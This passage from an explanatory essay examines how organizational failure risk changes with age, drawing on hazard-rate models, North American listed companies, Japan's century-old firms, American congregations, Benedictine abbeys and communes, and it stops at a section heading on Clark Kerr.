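Two other explanations predict that old organizations become more likely to fail. One is the liability of obsolescence, in which an organization keeps the strategy and structure of its early years while the world around it changes. The other is the liability of senescence, in which it deteriorates internally as it accumulates rules, sunk costs and entrenched leaders. For example, a well-run typewriter company could fail from obsolescence when its customers switch to computers, or it could fail from senescence while people still want typewriters because its rules make even changing a supplier slow.

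Ruef explains that if a population's environment stopped changing, obsolescence would stop raising the hazard rate, but senescence would continue to do so. Since real environments do change, researchers need to measure how quickly they change to distinguish the two, and they cannot do this from founding and closing dates alone.

In *A Time to Grow and a Time to Die*, Barron, West and Hannan (1994) studied credit unions (member-owned savings and loan cooperatives) in New York City from 1914 to 1990. The study has become a standard example of a failure rate that rises with age. Selection cannot produce such a rise, so if the rise is real, at least some credit unions became more likely to fail as they got older. It is unclear from the rise alone whether the cause was internal decay or changes in the city, and later researchers have cited the study in support of both explanations.

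Old organizations may also fail because they try to change. Ruef suggests that replacing an organization's basic goals may be especially dangerous once its routines are rigid, while changing a product or technology may do less damage. If so, an old organization could be quite safe until its leaders attempt a major reform.

### How size changes the apparent effect of age

Older organizations tend to be larger, and larger organizations fail less often, so researchers who ignore size may attribute its protective effect to age. Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos, drawing on earlier reviews, report in *Organizational Obsolescence, Drifting Tastes, and Age-Dependence in Organizational Life Chances* (2015) that the hazard rate among old organizations tends to fall with age when researchers ignore size, and to rise with age when they control for size as it changes over time.

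An invented population shows how this reversal can happen.

| Size | Share of young organizations | Yearly hazard when young | Share of old organizations | Yearly hazard when old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 10% | 30% | 12% |
| Large | 10% | 2% | 70% | 3% |
| All | 100% | 9.2% | 100% | 5.7% |

Within each size class, old organizations are more likely to fail than young ones. But the overall hazard rate falls with age, from 9.2% to 5.7%, because most of the old organizations are large, and large organizations fail less often.

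The average size of surviving organizations can increase with age even if none of them grows, because small organizations with few resources tend to fail early. Le Mens and colleagues therefore suggest that controlling for size partly corrects for this selection. In their view, each organization could be losing resources as it ages while the average survivor still has more than the average newcomer.

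But if organizations become safer because they grow, controlling for size hides part of the benefit of age. Small size may also be a symptom of trouble, since failing organizations often lay off staff before they close. Whether to control for size therefore depends on the question. Someone who knows only that a credit union is fifty years old should use the hazard rate for all credit unions of that age. If they also know that it has remained small, they should expect a higher risk.

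In Daniel Levinthal's 1991 work, the estimated effect of age on failure depended on the statistical model. When he fitted the Makeham model, a standard hazard-rate curve, to a population of organizations, failure appeared to become less likely with age. He then fitted a random walk to the same data, with organizations failing when their resources reached zero. Those estimates implied that individual organizations became more likely to fail as they aged. Both results can describe the data because the survivors of a declining population are disproportionately the organizations that had good luck. The random walk also relies on assumptions, so its result isn't necessarily the correct one.

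### Competition at founding

By the late 1990s, researchers had evidence for several incompatible age patterns. In 1998, Hannan used formal logic to try to derive them from shared assumptions. His theory explained an organization's hazard rate by its initial endowment, capabilities, inertia and market position. One weakness was that the theory assumed distinct periods of life, with obsolescence beginning at the same age for every organization in a population. It could therefore describe a change from falling to rising risk but not explain when the change would come.

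In 2011, Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos proposed a model in which the timing depends on each organization's circumstances. Every organization has a stock of capital, which includes money, skills and social ties, and its hazard rate falls as this stock grows. The stock grows if the organization attracts enough support from its audience, meaning the customers, employees, officials and others who control the resources it needs. The model measures its success by its share of the total appeal in its market:

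fitness = A/(A + C)

Here A is the organization's appeal to the audience, and C is the combined appeal of its competitors. The organization's costs determine a threshold above which it gains capital and its hazard rate falls. Below the threshold, it loses capital and its hazard rate rises.

The 2011 model assumes that A increases with age, up to a limit, as members learn to do their jobs and deal with the audience, while C stays constant. Suppose an organization's appeal starts at 12 and approaches 20, and it needs a fitness of 10% to cover its costs. The shape of the curve then depends on the level of competition.

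| Competitors' appeal | Fitness at founding | Fitness in the long run | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 11.8% | 18.2% | Falls at every age |
| 150 | 7.4% | 11.8% | Rises, then falls |
| 250 | 4.6% | 7.4% | Rises at every age |

The organization and its rate of learning are the same in all three markets. In the least competitive market, the organization covers its costs from the start and shows a liability of newness. In the middle case, it loses capital until its appeal reaches about 16.7 and gains capital afterwards, which produces a liability of adolescence. In the most competitive market, learning never makes up for the poor start, and the organization's risk of failure keeps rising with age, which Le Mens and colleagues call a liability of aging.

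A difficult start can continue to affect an organization after conditions improve, because years of losses leave it with less capital to fall back on than a competitor of the same age that began in an easier market. Researchers could test the model by comparing restaurants or brewpubs that opened near many local competitors with those that opened near few. If the model is right, an early rise in the hazard rate should be more common in the crowded places.

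### Drifting tastes

The 2011 model assumes that appeal never declines with age, so it can't account for obsolescence. Like the 2015 model, it divides appeal into two parts. Intrinsic appeal depends on how closely the organization's product or service fits what the audience wants, and engagement is how well the organization presents and delivers it. In the 2011 model, engagement improves with age, but the model doesn't specify how intrinsic appeal changes. In the 2015 model, intrinsic appeal can decline. Actual appeal equals intrinsic appeal multiplied by a fraction that rises with engagement but can't exceed 1, so good service can't make up for a product that nobody wants.

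Le Mens and colleagues treat products and tastes as positions in a space whose dimensions are features, such as the colour, flavour and origin of a beer. The further a product is from the audience's tastes, the lower its intrinsic appeal. Tastes move away from their old position at a speed of at least d. The organization can follow them, but its maximum speed of change, called its adaptive capacity, declines towards zero as it ages.

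These assumptions lead to obsolescence in a few steps:

1. At some age, the organization's adaptive capacity falls below d and stays there. The model calls this the onset of obsolescence.
2. From then on, the audience's tastes can move faster than the organization, and the distance between them eventually grows without limit.
3. Intrinsic appeal approaches zero, and actual appeal has to follow because it can never be larger.
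4. With competitors' appeal constant, the organization's fitness falls below the threshold for good. It loses capital, and its hazard rate rises with age.

Suppose an audience's tastes move one unit a year, and a new organization can move up to three units a year to follow them, but this maximum speed halves every ten years. At about age 16, its maximum speed falls below that of the audience's tastes. After that, it can move only another 14.4 units, however long it survives. Even if it matched the audience's tastes perfectly at age 16, it would be at least 21 units behind by age 50.

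The hazard rate may not start rising right at age 16, because improvements in service may outweigh the worsening fit for a while. The theory therefore makes no firm prediction for the years just after that age. Before then, an organization that keeps up with its audience follows one of the earlier patterns. If it started above the threshold, its hazard rate falls and later rises, in a U shape. If it started below the threshold but crossed it in time, the rate rises, falls and rises again. If it never crossed, the rate rises early and late in life, with no definite prediction for some of the years between.

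In the model, obsolescence can occur even if newcomers offer nothing better than the old organizations did when they were new. In the usual account of innovation, by contrast, competitors with superior products drive out established firms. The model still requires newcomers, because the combined appeal of the competition can stay constant while old organizations lose their appeal only if others enter the market with products that suit current tastes.

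The more doubtful assumptions are that tastes keep moving away from what an organization offers and that its ability to adapt approaches zero. If tastes moved in cycles, an organization that stood still might come back into fashion. If leaders could restore its ability to change, for instance by replacing long-serving staff, they could delay the onset of obsolescence. Le Mens and colleagues expect obsolescence to be less likely where tastes hardly move, as with churches, local bank branches and bakeries in European cities. They expect the hazard rate to rise from an early age in video-game design, semiconductor production and hospitals, where conditions change quickly and specialized investments make it hard to adapt.

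### A test on American breweries

Le Mens and colleagues extended Levinthal's random walk to test the theory. In their version, a brewery's capital changes each year by a random amount plus an amount that depends on the brewery's age. The data covered 553 American microbreweries and 929 brewpubs, which are pubs that brew their own beer.

The estimates suggest that the average brewpub loses capital until it is 3.9 years old, gains it until 12.6, and then loses it again. This corresponds to a liability of adolescence followed by obsolescence. Most of the brewpubs operated between 1980 and 1997, when American beer drinking was changing a great deal, so it is plausible that tastes had moved away from the older ones. For microbreweries, the estimated obsolescence effect was close to zero and so imprecise that the true effect could be positive or negative.

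Even the brewpub result is weaker than it first appears. Adding obsolescence improves the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, from −672.3 to −669.6. If obsolescence had no effect, a standard test would give an improvement at least this large about 2% of the time. The accepted manuscript also reports a Bayesian information criterion of 1373.4, compared with 1378.7 for the older model. This criterion penalises extra parameters, and lower scores are better. But 1373.4 is what the formula gives for five parameters, and the model with obsolescence has six. Counting all six raises the score to 1380.2, slightly worse than the older model's. And because the period was so short, few brewpubs can have been much older than 12.6 years, the age at which the decline supposedly begins.

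### Differences between populations

A much larger study, *Establishment Exits in Germany* (2012), found a similar pattern in a sample of half of all West German establishments (individual workplaces such as shops and factories) from 1975 to 2006. Those up to five years old were substantially more likely to close than older ones, and larger establishments were less likely to close than small ones. The exit rate fell with age to a minimum, then rose as a liability of aging set in. The average exit rate also rose considerably over these three decades, so unless the analysis separates age from calendar year, part of any increase at higher ages could come from worse conditions in later years. A workplace can also close while the company that owns it continues to operate.

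Aging can both strengthen and weaken organizations in the same population. Among American communes, *Paradise Lost?* found strong support for both maturation, which lowers the hazard rate, and senescence, which raises it.

No single age pattern holds across all these populations. The best-supported finding is that organizations are more likely to fail when young than once established, although the risk may peak some time after founding. The evidence on old organizations is more mixed, and results often depend on whether researchers compare organizations of the same size. The commune study reaches back to 1609, but most of these records cover fairly short periods, such as 76 years for the credit unions and less than two decades for most of the brewpubs. They therefore provide little evidence on whether a 300-year-old institution is less likely to fail than a 100-year-old one.

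## Ordinary companies and companies more than a century old

Companies leave better records than most institutions. Stock-market data for North America cover tens of thousands of companies over sixty years, and Japan has enough firms more than a century old to allow a rough estimate of how often they fail.

### Listed companies in North America

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, used Compustat, a database of company accounts, to study companies that traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They began with 28,853 companies and dropped the 2,292 that never reported any sales, which left 26,561. They measured a company's life from the year it first reported sales to the database until the year it stopped reporting them. If a company stopped reporting for a few years and then resumed, they counted neither a death nor a second birth.

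Under this definition, every takeover counts as a death. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45.1% of the deaths, while bankruptcy and liquidation together account for only 8%. Most of the rest fall under "unlisted" (15.2%) or "other" (28%).

Nearly 6,900 companies were already listed in 1950 or still listed in 2009, so the data give only their minimum lifespans. The estimated half-life, the time it takes for half of a group of new entrants to disappear, depends on how an analysis treats these censored cases.

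| Method | Includes censored companies? | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve fitted to completed lives | No | 7.0 years |
| Kaplan–Meier (multiplies together each year's share of survivors) | Yes | 10.5 years |
| Nelson–Aalen (adds up each year's hazard) | Yes | 10.8 years |
| Maximum likelihood (deaths divided by total company-years) | Yes | 11.9 years |

The seven-year figure is too low. Half of the companies that entered in 1975 were still there almost 12 years later. The maximum-likelihood estimate corresponds to a hazard rate of 5.8% a year, compared with 9.9% when the analysis leaves out the censored companies.

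Daepp and colleagues conclude that the hazard rate barely depends on age, so a company that has been listed for thirty years is about as likely to disappear next year as one listed for five. They found much the same pattern within each business sector, among companies that entered in the same year, and when they analyzed mergers and other endings separately.

The fit is worse at both ends of the curve. Fewer companies disappear in their first few years than a constant hazard would predict. This "liability of adolescence" may come from the money raised by going public. Later, the curve fitted to the Kaplan–Meier estimates levels off with 7.5% of companies still alive. Taken literally, it implies a hazard rate of 6.8% at entry, 5.5% after 20 years and 2.9% after 40. Daepp and colleagues also fitted a curve to the years from 1975 onwards, because the database contains almost no deaths in its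 first two decades. That curve levels off at 23.5%, and its implied hazard rate falls by more than half within 20 years. Some of this may reflect the short observation period, but they acknowledge that more companies may live for a very long time than a constant hazard would predict.

A flat hazard rate could also hide some ageing in individual companies. Those that were larger at entry tended to live longer, so they would make up a growing share of the survivors and lower the group's rate.

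British data suggest a similar overall hazard rate. *Corporate Darwinism* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2021) reports that only 19 of 1,513 British companies survived the 70 years after 1948. A constant annual hazard rate of 5.8% would leave about 26 survivors, and a rate of 9.9% only one or two. But a single count after 70 years can't show whether the risk stayed constant.

### New businesses

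Statistics on new businesses are quite different. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, roughly a fifth of new workplaces close within a year, about half within five years and about two-thirds within ten. The yearly risk of closing therefore falls from about 20% in the first year to an average of 11% over the next four, and then to about 8% between the fifth and tenth years. The West German workplaces in the previous section also closed most often when they were young.

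Both results can be true because the official figures follow companies from their founding, while Daepp and colleagues follow them only once they are publicly traded. A restaurant that closes after eight months counts as an early death in the official figures but never appears in the data on public companies. A company that goes public has usually survived its first years and persuaded investors that it will survive several more, so the period when the liability of newness is greatest is largely over.

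The date of listing is also a poor guide to a company's real age. A manufacturer founded in 1900 and listed in 1960 enters the data at age zero, as does a software firm listed three years after its founding. The study shows that years since listing make little difference to the risk of failure. If that risk depended on years since founding, mixing companies of such different ages would make the pattern harder to see.

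The two sources also count different events. Mergers, bankruptcies and voluntary closures are competing risks, meaning separate causes of death whose hazard rates add up to the total. If bankruptcy and liquidation made up 8% of a total yearly hazard rate of 5.8%, a listed company's yearly risk from these two causes would be about 0.5%. Some of the deaths marked "other" may also have been failures, and if all of them were, the figure would be about 2%.

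### Japan's century-old firms

Daepp and colleagues recognized that firms several centuries old are hard to reconcile with their result. They calculated that if the world had 100 million firms and a constant hazard rate of about 10% a year, 4,500 firms might reach age 100 and none would reach 200. That is roughly the rate obtained by leaving out the censored companies. With their 5.8% estimate, about 300,000 firms would reach 100 and about 900 would reach 200.

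Japan has far more old firms than even the lower rate would produce. In December 2025, it had 46,708 firms with more than 100 years of history, according to a machine-written news summary, AI News NQ Analysis' *46,708 Long-Standing 'Shinise' Companies Nationwide* (2026). That was just over 3% of all firms, the highest share so far. If Japan's roughly 1.5 million firms had faced a constant hazard rate of 5.8%, and the same number had been founded every year, only about 4,500 would be that old. If fewer firms were founded in the past, the expected number would be even smaller. So the typical Japanese firm must have had a lower hazard rate than a North American listed company for at least part of its life. One likely reason is that small private firms are harder to buy than listed ones.

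Teikoku Databank, a credit-research company, counted 112 bankruptcies among century-old firms in the first eight months of 2026, according to *日本企业破产数量创13年新高，百年老店加速倒下*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (潘, 2026). The full-year record is 146, set in 2024. At the 2026 pace, the year's total would be 168, or 0.36% of all century-old firms.

Tokyo Shoko Research, another credit-research company, counted 10,300 bankruptcies with debts of at least ¥10 million among firms of all ages in 2025 (*Japan’s Corporate Bankruptcies Top 10,000 for Second Straight Year in 2025*). Teikoku Databank's national file lists about 1.5 million firms, according to its survey of company anniversaries in Saitama prefecture, *埼玉県・「周年記念企業」調査（2026年）* (2025). That gives a bankruptcy rate of 0.69%, nearly twice the rate for century-old firms. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different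 agencies and different years.

Most firms that disappear never go bankrupt. Teikoku Databank separately counts firms that stop operating or dissolve without insolvency proceedings, and it recorded 876 such closures in Kumamoto prefecture in 2025 (*熊本県・「休廃業・解散」動向調査（2025年）*, 2026). In Aomori prefecture, they were 7.1 times as common as bankruptcies (Teikoku Databank, *青森県・「休廃業・解散」動向調査（2025年）*, 2026). Nearly half of the Aomori firms had made a profit in their last financial year, and almost two-thirds had more assets than debts. Many had elderly owners with no successor, who chose to close while they could still pay everyone.

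Nobody should assume that the Aomori ratio applies to old firms across Japan, but it shows how much the missing closures could matter.

| Endings included | Century-old firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcies only | 0.36% a year | 0.69% a year |
| Bankruptcies, plus quiet closures at the Aomori ratio | 2.9% a year | 5.6% a year |

If the old firms' risk stayed constant, their median remaining life would be about 190 years on the first definition and 24 on the second. Their apparent advantage also depends on their ratio of quiet closures to bankruptcies being no higher than other firms'. If they had about 14 quiet closures for every bankruptcy, their total closure rate would match that of all firms. This is possible, since an old firm with savings and valuable land has more reason to close before it runs out of money.

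A second estimate comes from how quickly the number of century-old firms has grown. Figures that Japan for Sustainability (2011) published from Teikoku Databank imply a total of about 22,200 in early 2011, and this total had grown by about 24,500 by the end of 2025. Another 2,371 firms reach their hundredth year in 2026, according to *From Textiles to Manga*. If the same number had done so every year since 2011, about 740 firms a year would have left the group, or around 2% of its average size. The exit rate would be 1% with 2,000 new centenarians a year and 4% with 3,000. If Teikoku Databank also added firms to its files that were already over a century old, the true exit rate would be higher than this method suggests. The method supports a total exit rate of a few per cent a year rather than a few tenths of one per cent.

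The rate also varies from year to year. 張's Hong Kong news report, *日本百年企業破產8月內達112間 較去年同期增24% 創近廿年最高*, says that bankruptcies among century-old Japanese firms rose 24% from the same months of 2025, from about 90 to 112, the highest level since 2007. Rising costs, labour shortages and a lack of successors affected many businesses at once. Chance could explain much of a rise this small, so it is weak evidence that century-old firms have suddenly become more fragile.

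### Kongō Gumi

Both Japanese counts leave out firms that end by being sold. The most famous example is Kongō Gumi, a temple builder. By tradition it dates from 578, when a carpenter from Korea came to Osaka to work on the Shitennō-ji temple, and the Kongō family ran the business for about forty generations. Daepp and colleagues note that the company went into liquidation in 2006 and the Takamatsu Corporation bought its assets. A Takamatsu subsidiary still builds and repairs temples under the name Kongō Gumi.

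Whether Kongō Gumi, the oldest company in the world, ended in 2006 depends on how a company is defined. It ended that year, after about 1,428 years, if a company is defined by its ownership, in this case by the Kongō family, or as the legal body that owes its debts. It still exists if a company is a name or a group of people with a particular trade. Each definition gives a different termination, the event that a dataset counts as the end of an institution.

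A choice like this makes little difference among young firms, because there are so many of them, but it makes a large difference among the oldest. Japan for Sustainability's figures include only 39 firms more than 500 years old, so counting one more ending in a given year would raise their hazard rate by about 2.6 percentage points.

In a less dramatic case, Kadoya Sesame Mills, which dates from 1858, left the stock market with the support of a private-equity firm, according to *Japonya'da asırlık şirketler bir bir kapanıyor*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. In Compustat, a company that goes private counts as dead, even if its customers notice no change. The estimated annual risk for listed companies is roughly 0.5% if only bankruptcy and liquidation count as endings, but 5.8% if all exits do, which is about twelve times as high. In the Japanese bankruptcy figures, the difference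 between century-old firms and all firms is only about twofold.

### What a list of survivors leaves out

Lists of the world's oldest companies can't show how risky it is to be an old company, because they leave out the companies that closed. Suppose two towns each have ten inns that are 300 years old. If the first town had 20 inns 300 years ago, half of them survived, which implies an average hazard rate of 0.23% a year. If the second had 2,000, one in 200 survived, and the average rate was 1.8%.

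The age breakdown published in 2011 shows how misleading such a list can be. About 90% of the century-old firms were between 100 and 150 years old, and 605 firms were more than 300. Treating these numbers as a survival curve would give a hazard rate of 4.7% a year between ages 100 and 150, 0.85% between 150 and 300, and 1.4% between 300 and 500. Firms would seem much more likely to close between ages 100 and 150 than later.

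A more likely explanation is that Japan industrialized in the late nineteenth century, so many more firms started between 1861 and 1911 than in earlier periods. Without a record of how many firms started in each period, almost any hazard curve can fit the list. In Saitama, Teikoku Databank found 1,149 firms that turn 20 in 2026 and 1,103 that turn 10. Reading these counts as a survival curve would imply that more firms survive to 20 than to 10, which is impossible.

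Researchers could estimate the hazard rate at age 300 without knowing how many firms were founded, by counting how many firms now about that age close each year. The Japanese bankruptcy figures provide part of this count for century-old firms. But only a few hundred firms are over 300 years old, so researchers would need decades of complete records to distinguish a yearly risk of 0.3% from one of 0.5%.

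### Family, size and steady demand

Explanations for why companies last usually come from looking at survivors. The economist Shigeto Nagai, whom 潘 quotes, attributes the survival of Japan's old firms to family owners who take a long view, close ties to their communities and living within their means. In 2011, Teikoku Databank's analysts attributed long life to the ability to adapt. This explanation is hard to test because any firm that has survived two centuries can claim to have adapted.

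The records of prizewinners have the same weakness. 100nen Keiei no Kai's *第7回 100年企業顕彰 贈賞式・講演会・祝賀会* (2026), the programme for an awards ceremony for century-old companies, praises a manufacturer that kept paying full wages when sales fell by a third and it lost money three years in a row. The policy may have saved the company by keeping its skilled workers. It could also have ruined other companies that tried it, but a programme honouring surviving companies would not include them.

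Family control is too common to explain much on its own. In Saitama, founders or their families run more than 80% of the firms celebrating an anniversary in 2026, many of which are only ten or twenty years old. Suppose 80% of the firms founded in 1926 were family firms. If 80% of the survivors are family firms too, family control made no difference to survival. If 90% are, family firms were 2.25 times as likely as other firms to last the century. In both cases, the great majority of the surviving firms would be family firms.

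A family firm also needs an heir. The inn company Ichijō, another of the prizewinners, opened its first bathhouse in 1560 and passed to a new generation when its nineteenth head died in 2003. Many other firms have nobody to take over. Across Japan, the lack of a successor contributed to 312 bankruptcies of firms of all ages in the first half of 2026, as 張 reports, and in Aomori 72% of the owners who closed their firms were at least 70. Japanese business families have traditionally reduced this risk by adopting an adult heir, often a son-in-law. Adoption plausibly helps because it lets a family choose from more candidates, but a list of old firms that adopted heirs would not show that it does, because some of the firms that disappeared had adopted heirs too.

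The case that small size helps firms survive is weaker. Most old firms are small, but so are most firms of any age, and many of the firms that went bankrupt in 2025 were tiny. In the North American data, companies that were larger at the start lasted longer. Small firms that sell only within Japan have had particular trouble passing on higher costs to their customers. Staying small might still protect a firm from reckless expansion or a takeover, so the effect of size could depend on which cause of failure is most common at the time.

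Steady local demand has better theoretical support, since a firm is less likely to become obsolete if tastes hardly change. Japan's old firms include many makers of sake, sweets and Buddhist objects. But Sube Shoten, which had made tofu since 1877, stopped operating in May 2026 because its margins were low and its ingredients had become too expensive, even though people in Japan still eat plenty of tofu. Steady demand may not keep a firm open if customers won't pay what its product now costs to make.

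Working in manufacturing, wholesale or retail also shows little sign of protecting old firms from failure. These industries make up about 70% of Japan's century-old firms and 71% (80 of 112) of the century-old firms that went bankrupt in the first eight months of 2026. Old firms may be concentrated in these industries simply because that is where people started businesses a century ago.

A fair test of any of these explanations would need a complete list of the firms operating at some past date, such as every sake brewer in one prefecture in 1926, including those that were later sold or closed.

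## Churches, monasteries, communes and universities

Researchers have complete lists of some religious bodies, but not of old companies. Historians have recorded every Benedictine abbey that ever existed in parts of German-speaking Europe, and sociologists have followed up a national sample of American congregations to see which had closed.

A religious order or denomination can outlast many of its member communities. A congregation is a single group that worships together, and an abbey is a single house of monks or nuns. An order such as the Benedictines links many houses, a denomination links many congregations, and a tradition such as Christianity contains many denominations. A listed company, which typically lasts about a decade, is a single unit, so it is more comparable to a parish than to the long-lived Catholic Church, which is a whole network.

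A network of institutions can last much longer than its typical member. Suppose an order has 100 houses and founds no more, and each house has a 1% chance of closing each year, independently of the others. About half of the houses close within 69 years, but the last one closes after about 520 years on average. If the order keeps replacing the houses it loses, it may never end, unless something closes all of them at once. The studies in this section follow individual congregations, abbeys and communes, so their failure rates do not apply to whole denominations or orders.

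### Congregations

In *Dearly Departed* (2008), Anderson, Martinez and colleagues checked in early 2005 which of 1,234 American congregations from a 1998 survey were still active, using internet searches, then denominational yearbooks, then direct contact with the rest. According to Duke Today's *Only 1 Percent of Religious Congregations Close Each Year, Study Finds* (2008), 27 had disbanded, or 2.2%. The survey included too many large congregations, which rarely close. Correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 6.6% of congregations had closed in six and a half years, or about 1% a year. With so few closures in the sample, that estimate could easily be off by a third through chance alone.

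Even so, the rate is very low. For comparison, Duke Today gives yearly rates of 2.3% for volunteer social service organizations, 5% for California wineries and 9% for peace movement groups.

The researchers did not take this as a sign of good health. They counted a congregation as active if it held regular worship services, which even a very weak one can do, so the 1% rate partly reflects how little a congregation has to do to count as active. A few loyal members give more money and time, rent out part of the building or draw on savings, and cut everything except one weekly service. The congregation may go on like this for years until something like a serious quarrel closes it. A winery in the same condition would probably have closed long before.

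Newer figures are a little higher. Religion News Service (2021) reports that Lifeway Research found 4,500 Protestant church closures and only about 3,000 openings in 2019, compared with 3,700 closures in 2014. The 2019 count drew on 34 denominations and groups that make up about 60% of American Protestantism. If the 4,500 closures are an estimate for all of the country's 320,000 to 350,000 Protestant churches, the yearly closure rate is about 1.3% to 1.4%. If they cover only the 34 groups, it is a little over 2%. For 2024, Lifeway estimated 4,000 closures, about 1.4% of Protestant churches.

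A widely repeated forecast of 15,000 church closures in 2025 would have meant a rate of about 4%. Boston University points out that nobody knows how to confirm such numbers, because denominational records are often out of date and many churches belong to no denomination. The total can also grow despite closures. Christianity Today (2017) reports sociologist Simon Brauer's estimate that 30,000 congregations closed between 2006 and 2012, while the overall number grew.

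The best evidence on how age affects closure comes from *When the Final Bell Tolls* (2008), a study of more than 15,000 congregations in the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) and the Church of the Nazarene. Congregations were especially likely to close when newly founded and again after 40 to 50 years. The early risk fits the liability of newness, but the later one counts against a Lindy effect and, if real, means that some congregations weaken as they age.

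One possible reason is that the founding members are dying by then. Another is that the neighbourhood has changed around the church. Founding dates could also be part of the reason. If many of these congregations started in the suburbs of the 1950s, they turned 40 or 50 during the same decades of declining attendance.

The ages of existing congregations are less informative. In tables from the National Congregations Study (2022), the median founding date is 1938 for the 1998 survey and 1959 for the 2018–19 survey, so the median age was about 60 years in both. A constant hazard rate of 1% a year with steady foundings would produce a median age of 69, which is fairly close, but many other combinations of foundings and closures would also produce a median near 60.

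### Benedictine abbeys

The record for abbeys goes back much further. *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys*, by Rost, Inauen and colleagues, covers all 133 Benedictine abbeys that ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. The researchers wanted to know how the abbeys had coped with leaders who used their position to enrich themselves, a problem companies also face.

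The average life of the 133 abbeys was 604 years as of 2008. Rost and colleagues then left out the period before the year 1000, ignored temporary closures, and counted an abbey as two if it reopened after any other closure. This gave them 150 foundations with an average life of 463 years.

That average counts the 25 surviving abbeys as if they had closed in 2008. Dividing the 125 closures by the total years all the abbeys existed gives a yearly hazard rate of 0.18%, or a mean life of about 555 years if the rate is constant. Dividing the closures from each cause by the same total gives that cause's rate.

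| Outcome | Abbeys | Average life | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed by outside force | 79 | 568 years | 0.11% |
| Closed by internal failure | 40 | 353 years | 0.06% |
| Closed voluntarily | 6 | 540 years | 0.01% |
| Still open in 2008 | 25 | 287 years so far | – |
| All | 150 | 463 years | 0.18% |

Internal failure accounts for 40 closures: 20 abbeys were mismanaged, 11 became another kind of religious house, and nine lost control of their own affairs, for example in a hostile takeover by a bishop or another abbey. That is 27% of the abbeys founded and 32% of those that closed. If internal failure had been the only danger, and its rate had stayed the same, the median abbey would have lasted about 1,200 years.

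Rost and colleagues credit the Benedictines' system of government for their monasteries' long survival. Monks elect their abbot, share in major decisions and commit themselves to one house for life, so they have a strong reason to object when the house is badly run. Monks from other houses also inspect it. This explanation is plausible, but the study has no comparison group of monasteries governed differently.

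Internal failure is also hard to separate from outside force. When Weissenohe Abbey closed in 1554, the Reformation was under way, but the abbey was also in debt, undisciplined and short of recruits. Rost and colleagues acknowledge that an abbey's wealth or bad reputation may have helped turn rulers against it. If a quarter of the closures attributed to outside force were really internal failures, the internal share of all closures would rise from 32% to about 48%.

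They also note that the last failure from mismanagement came in 1862, and take this as a sign that the system improved. But few abbeys were left to fail by then. If an average of 20 were open between 1862 and 2008, we would expect fewer than two internal failures at the old rate, with about a 19% chance of none.

### When one decision closes hundreds of houses

More than 40 of the abbeys in the sample closed in 1802 and 1803, when German rulers took over church property, partly to make up for land they had lost to France. The youngest had reopened in 1695 and the oldest, Amorbach, dated from about 700, so surviving about a thousand years longer did not protect Amorbach from closing at the same time.

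The English dissolution was even more complete. In 1536, Parliament ordered the closure of most monasteries with an income below £200 a year, and over the next four years Henry VIII's government pressed the larger ones into surrendering. By 1540, about 800 religious houses in England and Wales had closed. Glastonbury Abbey closed in 1539 after more than eight centuries. Bisham Abbey, which Henry had refounded in December 1537, closed in June 1538.

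If each of the 800 English houses in 1536 had been a separate risk with the German abbeys' long-run hazard rate, about six would have been expected to close in four years. The average rate may be a reasonable guide over many centuries, but it is useless for estimating the chance that all the houses close together. That chance depends on how often a government turns against monasteries, and the record contains very few such events. Rost and colleagues' 79 closures by outside force came mostly from two upheavals, the Reformation and the secularization of the early nineteenth century. The yearly rate of 0.11% for these closures is therefore much less certain than it would be if the 79 closures were independent.

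Fourteen of the abbeys that closed in 1802 and 1803 had started or restarted between 1083 and 1145. On a graph of hazard by age, they would produce a sudden peak at around 700 years, which could be mistaken for ageing. Abbeys that failed internally had shorter lives partly because internal failures happened throughout the period, while the largest wave of forced closures came some 700 years after many of the foundings.

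Governments also revived some abbeys. In Württemberg, several abbeys that had closed in the Reformation reopened around 1630, when the Catholic side was winning the Thirty Years' War, and closed again in 1648 under the peace settlement. King Ludwig I of Bavaria later supported the revival of abbeys that had closed in 1803, including Metten. Metten opened in 766, closed after Hungarian raids around 910, reopened in 1157, closed in 1803 and reopened in 1840. It can be counted as one institution more than 1,200 years old with long gaps, or as the third abbey on the same site.

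### Communes

Communes are much more fragile than abbeys. Members usually pool their property and work, so each can live off the efforts of the others. *Paradise Lost?* finds both maturation and senescence in American communes from 1609 to 1965. It also separates the age of a commune from the age of its design, the template of beliefs and rules that several communes may share.

Suppose a group sets up the first commune of a certain kind in 1800, and others copy it in 1850. In 1860, the copy is 10 years old but its design is 60. Comparing it with 10-year-old communes whose designs are new shows whether an old design helps. The study found strong evidence that it does, through what sociologists call legitimation. As a design becomes familiar, people accept it more readily, and communes that use it are less likely to fail. The evidence that old designs eventually become obsolete was weaker.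 A design can therefore become safer with age even while individual communes deteriorate. A founder who copies an old, successful design should not expect the new commune to be as safe as the design's long history suggests.

*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) examines why some communes lasted longer than others. It uses data on the rules and rituals of 83 nineteenth-century American communes to test the costly signalling theory of religion, which explains burdensome requirements as a way to build trust. Giving up alcohol or contact with outsiders is easier for a sincere believer than for someone who has come for free meals, so strict rules keep such people away, and members show one another that they are committed by following them.

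Religious communes generally outlasted secular ones. Sosis and Bressler found that religious communes with more demanding requirements also lasted longer, but they found no such pattern among secular communes. This suggests that a sacrifice helps a commune last only if members find it meaningful. If a secular commune bans coffee, for example, its members can ask for a reason and reject it, so the ban may only annoy them. Sosis and Bressler conclude that their results support some aspects of the theory, and they discuss its shortcomings.

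Communes could also have more rules because they lasted longer. A commune that survives for 80 years has more time to adopt rules than one that collapses after two, and it leaves more documents in which historians can find its rules. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare the rules that each commune had in its first year. Members' devotion could also explain both the strict rules and the long survival. A commune whose members are already devoted can impose strict rules without driving them away, and it might have lasted just as long with looser rules.

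### Clark Kerr's count

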